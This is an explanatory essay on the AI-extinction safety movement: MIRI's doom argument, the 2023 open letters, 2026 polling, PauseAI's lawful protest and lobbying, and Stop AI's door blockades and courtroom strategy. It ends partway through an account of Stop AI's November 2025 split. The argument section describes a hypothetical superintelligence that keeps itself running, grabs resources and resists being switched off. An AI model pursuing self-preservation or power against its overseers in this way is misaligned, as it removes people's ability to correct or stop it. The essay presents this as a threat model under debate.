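# Radical Activism in the AI Safety Movement and the Turn from Alarm to Policy Work

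## How fear of AI extinction became a public movement

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, advocates and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them are most concerned about extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all or nearly all humans. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how this concern grew into a field of study, and defines the field's aim as preventing AI risks that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. For most of the field's history, few people outside it read its work. Then, over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023, two open statements and a magazine essay brought the possibility of extinction to the attention of newspapers, governments and the general public.

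Two overlapping communities, the rationalists and effective altruists, supplied much of the movement's early argument and many of its people. The rationalist community centers on the online forum LessWrong, where writers debated AI extinction long before the press took an interest. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers do the most good, became a main source of staff and funding for AI safety.

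### Why some researchers expect superintelligence to be lethal

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has built such a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has made the case for longer than almost anyone and in its bleakest form. It goes roughly like this:

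1. Companies are trying to build it. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from 2025, starts from the stated goal of the leading AI companies: a system general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to delicate social situations.
2. Nobody designs the contents of such a system by hand. In deep learning, the method behind current AI, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers automatically until the output scores well. MIRI (2024), in a briefing on extinction risk, called the results tangles that humans cannot read, and "grown" more than designed. Engineers can watch how the system behaves, but they cannot reliably look inside and check what it is aiming at.
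3. A superintelligence will act as if it has goals. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, which is also what the companies want to sell. The machine need not be conscious for this to hold.
4. Very different goals lead to the same dangerous intermediate steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the instrumental convergence thesis, and *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* builds on it. A system with almost any aim does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. Humans can switch it off, and they use resources that it could use.
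5. Humans would lose the contest, and would not get a second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures. Here the first serious failure kills the engineers along with everyone else.

The fourth step of the argument does not require the AI to be malicious. Yudkowsky expressed this step in his 2023 essay for TIME, in a line his readers still repeat: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon and forcefully.

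That figure is far from a consensus. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the core of the argument the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and note that it holds only under certain assumptions. The argument depends heavily on inferring a system's actual goals from its possible ones. MIRI reasons that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing its goals is no reason for optimism. But developers shape a system's goals by training it on human writing and rewarding behavior they like, and anyone who thinks this mostly works will estimate a much lower risk. The usual reply returns to the second step of the argument, that good behavior in testing is weak evidence about a far more capable system whose workings nobody can read. Many people in effective altruism accept the outline of the argument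 but put the risk below 20%, which they still consider serious.

Many advocates see the problem as urgent because they fear superintelligence could arrive before researchers know how to make it safe. In September 2024 MIRI would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two, and said it would be surprised if the wait were still several decades. The near end of that range has now passed, though MIRI had offered it only as a possibility. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that capabilities were running far ahead of safety research. He wrote that AI took more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and that making superintelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half that long, or thirty years or more. Many advocates also fear recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that builds more capable AI, which then does the same. If that process starts, the time left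 for safety work could shrink from years to months.

### The quiet years

Until 2023, most people who believed this argument responded by researching alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend. A typical piece of outreach from the period is *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave to engineers at Google. He used the toy task of filling a cauldron to show how simple instructions go wrong, and discussed the problem of giving a machine a working suspend button. He presented alignment as a technical problem that he hoped the engineers would find interesting.

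Campaigners use "theory of change" to mean the steps by which a group expects its activity to produce a result. People who feared AI extinction aimed to solve alignment, or get close, and then persuade whoever built the systems to use the solution. This gave them a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and many took jobs there. By 2023 OpenAI's declared plan was to have a future AI do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that hearing this plan "ought to be enough to get any sensible person to panic."

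The subject stayed out of the newspapers for several reasons. Talk of human extinction sounded like science fiction, and a researcher who raised it risked being taken for a crank. Some effective altruists thought calls for bans would antagonise the developers whose cooperation they needed. Others worried that if campaigners raised the alarm and several years passed without a disaster, the public would be harder to rouse the next time.

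Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that many researchers inside the companies expected a catastrophe and were more willing to say so in private than in public. Each kept working in the belief that others would carry on if they quit. This collective action problem was another obstacle to private persuasion, because convincing any one researcher would not stop the work. Yudkowsky had also begun to hear from friends that when people outside the industry first learned of the risk, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology. Though only a handful of anecdotes, these reports suggested that the public might be easier to convince than the experts he had spent twenty years trying to persuade.

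### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, in mid-March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. It came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules under outside audit, while policymakers worked on regulators, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power. Work on less powerful AI could continue.

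Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the first 1,100 or so signatories of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter calling for a pause included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The number of signatories later reached 31,810. The text leaked on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff explained that they had written the letter themselves in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They cited as a precedent the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments that biologists observed in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules. They also guessed that the companies would privately welcome a pause, since competition was driving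 them to continue.

No leading company paused, so the letter failed in its stated demand, but it worked very well as publicity. FLI's own list of early results was modest: UNESCO called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI, and a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, as he explained in TIME on 29 March. "Shut it all down," he wrote. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also called for a limit on computing power that would be lowered over the years, and for tracking every graphics processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even at some risk of nuclear war.

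The essay came up at a White House press briefing within days. Many readers took it as a call for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered in two addenda that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and that lawful force by states differs from force by private individuals. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and called his proposal extraordinary, citing Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a partial precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt his proposal.

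Effective altruists split over the essay. Some feared that it would alienate the public and make everyone who worried about AI look unhinged. Others thought he had merely been frank about what any serious treaty needs behind it. They disagreed mainly about the size of the risk. One side held that near-certain doom might justify risking nuclear war, but that a chance below 20% could not. The other answered that even a 10 or 15% chance would make AI a graver danger than nuclear war.

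The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, sought broad support instead. On 30 May it released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

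The statement's organisers wanted to make the subject respectable. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduced the preamble, in which they admitted that the most severe risks "can be difficult to voice." In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on LessWrong, they hoped to make it more acceptable to express concern about extinction in public. Because the statement was short, people could sign it without agreeing to a pause, a law or any other measure, so the heads of the companies could sign and continue their work.

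Critics have emphasised those last signatures. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that talk of extinction is an unusual moral panic because the industry itself spreads it. An executive who warns that a product could end civilisation also advertises its power and draws attention away from present harms, such as the strain that data centres put on electricity and water supplies. This may well explain why some executives find the language convenient, but it explains much less about MIRI, which has no AI product to sell and wants the industry closed. A speaker's motive also does not determine whether the argument is sound.

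MIRI changed course after 2023, announcing in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change had become its top priority. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier development. That May, MIRI (2024) stated its communications objective in the words of the TIME essay: shut it down. One reader of MIRI's strategy update applauded but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could now do outreach. FLI also hardened its demand. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and has 134,015 signatures by FLI's count.

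### From research papers to violence

Once extinction risk became a public cause, people who wanted to act on it had more tactics to choose from. The mildest are doing research and advising officials or companies. Lobbyists go further and press legislators for a particular law. Lawful protesters march, picket, hold signs or go on hunger strike. All of these people are trying to persuade someone else to act.

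Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept arrest to make a political point. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reported that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company first sold shares to the public. Property damage is more extreme than civil disobedience, and violence against people is more extreme still. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who attacked a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Those incidents are part of a wider backlash against AI, in which fear of extinction is one of many grievances. Direct action, which can fall into any of these categories, means acting on a target itself, for example by blocking a door, instead of asking officials to act.

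Sociologists call the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest its radical flank. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for the movement's moderates that this part causes. Researchers have measured it in other movements. Radical demands don't always come with radical tactics. In 2023, for example, Yudkowsky made an extremely radical demand in a magazine article.

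Many people in the movement believe AI could kill everyone yet act with restraint, which outsiders find strange. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. People have broken laws, and done worse, over far fewer deaths. Yet most of those who believe in such a risk write papers, brief legislators or stand on a pavement with a placard. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), written on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic, described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Perhaps they do not quite believe what they say, but knowing the size of a danger is not enough to know which acts would reduce it. A person who is sure of the danger may still think that sabotage or violence is wrong or would make matters worse.

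### Public opinion in autumn 2026

The public these advocates are trying to reach has turned against AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from March to October 2026. It uses only surveys with random samples, because anyone can sign up to an opt-in online panel. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% took the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited adults rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now. Concern was common in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, another of the five, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year,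 according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Much of this mood is American. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup study, more adults felt positive about AI than negative.

The most direct evidence on public fear of extinction comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. When asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of people were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reads the total, 73%, as the share who believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting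 on their own, the danger the movement mostly talks about.

Worry about extinction has also begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Most Americans support some kind of restraint on AI development. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Fewer people want a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options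 for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which is close to what FLI asked for in March 2023.

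## PauseAI: lawful protest and constituent lobbying

PauseAI is an international campaign group that organises lawful protests and lobbies politicians to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of that March. He had put his job on hold because he could not ignore the risk of extinction, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. For the group's first action, a handful of people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

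PauseAI has chapters in more than fifteen countries. A small paid team, PauseAI Global, coordinates them under Maxime Fournes, who left a ten-year career in deep learning and spent two years as a full-time volunteer, mostly building the French chapter. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, donors and tactics, and had three employees in mid-2026. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes its head, Holly Elmore, as a Harvard-trained evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

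The size of the membership depends on what one counts. About 200 people a month applied to volunteer in mid-2026, and the French chapter had more than a hundred paying members. The active core is smaller. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review written that spring, Joseph Miller, who runs the UK chapter, counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the UK campaign within days in September, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Most of them have probably done little beyond signing up.

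### From a worried citizen to a treaty

The group wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Under its proposal, an international agency would decide when anyone may build more powerful systems, and a large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs as precedents. It also describes a shortcut, which is to pause Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines, so a pause at any one of the three would stop the whole industry.

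The fullest account of how ordinary people could bring this about comes from da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from about June 2026. They ask the reader to imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on extinction risk, more or less believes it, and then does nothing, because no voter has ever written to her about it. They met a real case in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont told them she agreed but needed more public support. Their remedy runs roughly as follows:

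1. A worried person joins, usually through someone they already trust. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. All of them believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising.
2. The newcomer finds or starts a local group. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with a local leader, travels to the city to help hand out flyers, and then brings the group into a monthly call.
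3. Members write to their representatives and ask for meetings. The letters don't have to be eloquent. Politicians look at how many people write and how persistently, while policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI supply the detailed arguments.
4. A politician who agrees in private can now say so without standing alone.
5. Some shock, such as an AI disaster, brings a sudden rush of supporters. An organisation that already exists can turn this into a demand for negotiations before attention fades.
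6. A government with enough standing convenes talks, as Britain did with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Others join, and staying out becomes more costly.

PauseAI already takes the first three steps, but the last two depend on events it doesn't control. Da Rui and Fournes accept that a pause would also need agreement among experts and a finished technical plan, which they leave mostly to other organisations.

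### What volunteers do

PauseAI's joining page groups suggested tasks by how much time a person can spare. Someone with five minutes can share a post, and someone with an hour can hand out flyers or write letters. Five hours is enough to join a protest or meet a politician, and a few people work on strategy five days a week. Supporters can also use an online tool called Activoice to send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. PauseAI US has advertised for local group leaders who know something about AI governance and can give five to ten hours a week, according to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders apply today*.

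In a comment on the appeal, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia who works in IT automation described what lobbying is like for a beginner. The first cold email took about six hours to write. At the first meeting, a politician's staffer said that AI was not the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The co-founder left "confused and demoralised." The chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies, and an experienced member can go with new volunteers to their first meeting or attend in their place.

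PauseAI's training follows the same idea on a larger scale, as each organiser is supposed to train the next. About 60 volunteers attended the first PauseCon, a training conference in London in June 2025, for workshops on organising and public speaking, and for a protest. A second, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from fifteen countries, some of whom founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. One software developer who attended quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March.

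### Rules of conduct

Everyone at a PauseAI protest pledges to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression" and to treat police and bystanders with respect. The practical reason PauseAI gives in the pledge is that violence is the quickest way to undermine its message. PauseAI also rejects nonviolent lawbreaking. Two early members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted civil disobedience and went on to found Stop AI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The ban on lawbreaking covers both blockades and vandalism, whether or not property damage counts as violence.

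Other rules protect the group's image. Because people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, PauseAI asks members to be "extra careful to not look crazy" and to mention that many of them have technical backgrounds. Local groups pass press enquiries to their national chapter, and important ones go to the global communications director. Each chapter uses the name under a licence that PauseAI Global can withdraw. The global team has also promised to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence.

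The group's main forum, a Discord chat server, is harder to control because anyone can join. Moderators can warn or ban members. They had warned the suspect in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home about one ambiguous message, and they banned him after the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

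### From two protesters to about a thousand

Miller told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the first UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. For a while PauseAI compensated for low turnout by protesting in many places. Its organisers planned protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, and in May 2024 members protested in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. In June 2025 the group returned to DeepMind's office for its biggest protest yet, which drew a few dozen people.

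On 28 February 2026 protesters marched from OpenAI's London office past Meta's and Google's. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's present harms, co-organised the march and counted 500 people over the whole day. Miller considers any such figure rough, since people come and go, and he thinks somewhat more than half of the marchers came at least partly for PauseAI. The marchers demanded that company heads publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already backed a pause in principle, and complained that the British government had not even opened a consultation on AI safety legislation.

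Another protest followed outside Downing Street on 15 September, during the surge of sign-ups. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked it to the Anthropic researcher's warning. On 21 November, PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a turnout of around 1,000 without naming a source, and says PauseAI called it its largest rally. Turkey's state news agency, which covered the march itself, wrote only of "hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*). Several hundred is the safer figure. Either way, the march was probably PauseAI's largest protest, but very small for London.

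Miller estimated in the spring that attendance at UK protests was doubling about every seven months, though he warned against taking the number seriously. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to about 700 by late November, which is consistent with both reports. He also sketched a scenario in which growth continues until an AI disaster, after which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open treaty negotiations. Without the disaster, attendance growing at the same rate would reach a million in late 2032.

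Commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK*, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi roughly estimated the chance of this scenario at 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance of continued growth, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance of a government response. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of giving way, the result would be 7.5%, fifteen times Trazzi's estimate. Changing these numbers would not settle Trazzi's other two doubts, which were whether the march would have happened without PauseAI and how far Britain could move the rest of the world towards a treaty.

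### What the lobbying has produced

PauseAI has had its clearest results in parliaments, though they are modest. In August 2025 the UK chapter published an open letter, signed by 63 politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In its article about the letter, TIME established that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing fits PauseAI's account, but the company may have planned to do this anyway.

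That December the chapter helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety and sent every MP a memo beforehand. Miller believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled one of the chapter's proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill. This is about the closest link anyone can trace between PauseAI's volunteers and the text of a law, though tabling an amendment is far from passing it. Other efforts reached fewer people. Two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers attended the chapter's screening in Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill.

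The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected signatures from 152 professors for a statement on red lines for AI. In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight MEPs attended. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested there that the code of practice for general-purpose models could be expanded to include conditional limits on development. In the United States, Elmore's group demonstrated on Capitol Hill in April 2026 and met members of Congress. It now concentrates on sending volunteers to congressional offices in their home districts.

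### Objections to the protests and to the pause

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think it damages the movement's credibility. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, supported funding PauseAI but noted that FLI's statement on superintelligence had won far more support than PauseAI's similar demand. The commenter wrote that people seem to agree with a slowdown but don't want to associate with PauseAI. Fournes replied that FLI reaches more people, having spent $17 million in 2024. He also said that experts such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position, which lends some support to the commenter's point.

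Dave Kasten, another commenter, made a sharper complaint about Elmore's posts on X. He accused her of repeated personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and said she had likened him to a supporter of chattel slavery. He holds PauseAI Global partly responsible because it shares the name and has not spoken out. Alvaro Cuba, the US group's development director, defended the posts in general terms. He wrote that people who join AI companies hear mostly praise on X, and that there is value in confronting them with the view that the work is wrong. Another reader answered that this avoided the complaint, which was about how Elmore treats people. If Kasten's account is accurate, the posts do damage access, since the people he describes include some who lobby Congress for AI safety.

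The group also has trouble keeping its message on extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much more about other grievances against AI. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke of existential risk at the February march, but one marcher complained that a PauseAI speaker never mentioned extinction. The same marcher disputed a claim by da Rui and Fournes that people worried about present harms had been persuaded to support a pause in discussions after the march. The marcher wrote that the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march and that nobody seemed to change their mind.

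Critics point out that companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, while PauseAI Global has no organised presence in Asia and is separate from the American group that shares its name. One sympathetic reader guessed that a treaty to pause AI is three times more likely if the push starts with US policymakers than with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the ratio. Australian volunteers replied that their country has ties to both powers, and that a neutral state could propose terms neither power would see as surrender.

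PauseAI responds to the fear that China would race ahead by saying that it asks only for a binding international treaty, never for one side to stop alone. Da Rui and Fournes cite leading Chinese scientists who have signed warnings of catastrophe, a 2025 Chinese safety framework that lists loss of control among the risks, and a reported $295 billion Chinese plan for data centres. These suggest that China takes the danger seriously, but they give little indication of whether it would stop.

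The CeSIA commenter questioned whether politicians need public pressure, since the US government had recently banned Anthropic's Fable model without any. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act unprompted, but argued that a ban imposed overnight by one executive can be lifted just as quickly by another, and that a lasting treaty would need voters' support. Others worried that the AI industry could capture a mass movement or a regulator created by that movement, as happened with the Interstate Commerce Commission in the United States. PauseAI relies on its name as a defence, because supporters would notice if it began demanding something weaker than a pause.

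### Why PauseAI has so little money

PauseAI Global and its chapters spent less than $600,000 in total between 2023 and mid-2026. FLI is its largest funder, according to Goldman. ControlAI, which also campaigns on extinction risk, has about ten times PauseAI's budget, by Fournes's estimate, so a general lack of money for advocacy doesn't fully explain PauseAI's low spending.

Da Rui and Fournes attribute the lack of money to a view they often meet in AI safety, that public opinion has little influence on a decision like this or that nobody could build a strong enough movement in time. They consider both beliefs mistaken and see the lack of money as neglect, though someone who holds those beliefs would call it a sensible choice. The CeSIA commenter wondered whether the field gives advocacy less status than research, and whether groups do better when they keep their real demand out of their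 name. Kasten objects to Elmore, and would give nothing to PauseAI US while she is there, or to PauseAI Global while it keeps the shared name and glosses over the groups' common history. Another reader found her distance from the AI companies attractive, and was considering a donation partly because Anthropic's newly rich employees were unlikely to make one. These explanations come from applicants and onlookers, so they are weak evidence of what the large effective altruist funders thought.

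In mid-2026 PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand everywhere at once. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times its resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. The UK chapter, which costs about £100,000 a year, had guaranteed funding only until the end of June, but it was still protesting outside Downing Street in September.

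## Stop AI: blockades, a courtroom strategy and a founder's expulsion

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that uses civil disobedience to demand a permanent, worldwide ban on superintelligence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, after PauseAI US removed them for wanting to break the law. Its members hoped to get arrested, plead necessity, and present the case for extinction risk to a jury. One member eventually went before a jury, but by then Kirchner had disappeared and the group had warned the police about him.

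### A ban with no end date

PauseAI wants to halt frontier AI until people know how to build it safely. Stop AI's founders did not think people would ever know how. Kirchner said in an interview for KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* that there was no way to prove that something smarter than humans would stay safe forever. If he was right, a pause that lasts until someone has such a proof would in effect be a permanent ban. The ban Stop AI wants would also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human at most mental tasks.

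The two groups also worked to different timetables. In November 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years." Someone who believes that has little reason to support a plan to build up local chapters and wait for politicians to change their minds. Stop AI's website promised faster results, claiming that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" once enough people cooperate (quoted in Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

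Stop AI never attracted enough people. Its core was a handful of activists who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared, had been an electrical engineering technician in Seattle. Reichstadter, 45, left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign and had been arrested far more often. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kaufmyn, who is in her late sixties, taught for about forty years at City College of San Francisco and met the two founders at a demonstration in support of Palestine.

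### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Stop AI members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters several times between October 2024 and February 2025. Some already faced charges from 2024 when they returned on 22 February 2025 for the protest that led to Kaufmyn's trial. Reichstadter chained and locked the front door, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of it.

OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police detained several of them, issued citations and cut the chain.

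Kirchner had told the crowd through a bullhorn that they would put their bodies on the line to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it probably delayed little or no work.

### The plan to put extinction before a jury

The three defendants, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, readily admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial because it would give them an audience. The reason for a trespass normally matters little in court. It would become central under the necessity defence, a plea that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm, and they could then call witnesses on how dangerous AI is. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time that "a jury of normal people" had considered the extinction threat.

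They most wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator working for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where Altman was talking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served him with a subpoena. The stunt made national news. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

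Even with Altman in the witness box, the defence would have been hard to make out. California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, puts the burden on the defendant, who must show that six things are more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
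4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed it too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

If the evidence on any of these is too thin, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider the defence at all.

Kaufmyn had no trouble with the sixth element and little with the third. A chained door at an empty office put few people in danger, although District Attorney Brooke Jenkins later accused protesters of endangering public safety. The first element, an emergency, was harder to show. Kaufmyn could point to Geoffrey Hinton's 20% estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, or to Altman's remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us." But courts usually understand an emergency as something about to happen. Nobody suggested that OpenAI was about to finish a superintelligence,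 and a danger one to three years away is hard to call an emergency in that sense.

The second element was probably the weakest, because the police had offered her a legal alternative on the spot. She could also have written to legislators, as PauseAI's volunteers do. Stop AI answered that lawful methods are too slow for the time left. That might be true, but the blockade would then have to work faster than those methods. Reichstadter himself said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and led to the subpoena, and a protest that works through publicity depends on other people to prevent the harm later.

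This also weakens the fourth and fifth elements. Kaufmyn's fear was plainly sincere, and the support of eminent scientists makes it easier to call reasonable. But the law requires her to have reasonably believed that chaining this door was necessary to prevent the catastrophe, and expert testimony about AI can't do much to establish that.

California courts have also rejected the necessity defence from protesters who treat someone else's lawful activity as the harm. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), an appeal court refused it to anti-abortion protesters because necessity can't justify interfering with another person's constitutional rights. Training an AI model has no such protection, so the precedent doesn't settle Kaufmyn's case, but it suggests how reluctant judges are to let a jury rule on a political dispute through this defence.

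### The breakdown of November 2025

While the lawyers prepared for trial, the members argued about their message. Stop AI had carried banners reading "AI Will Kill Us All." In late October they elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. He thought people who get too frightened "just kind of shut down", and he wanted to talk about more than extinction. Kirchner disagreed. Hall and Kaufmyn say Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in mid-November after a quarrel over the wording for a demonstration.

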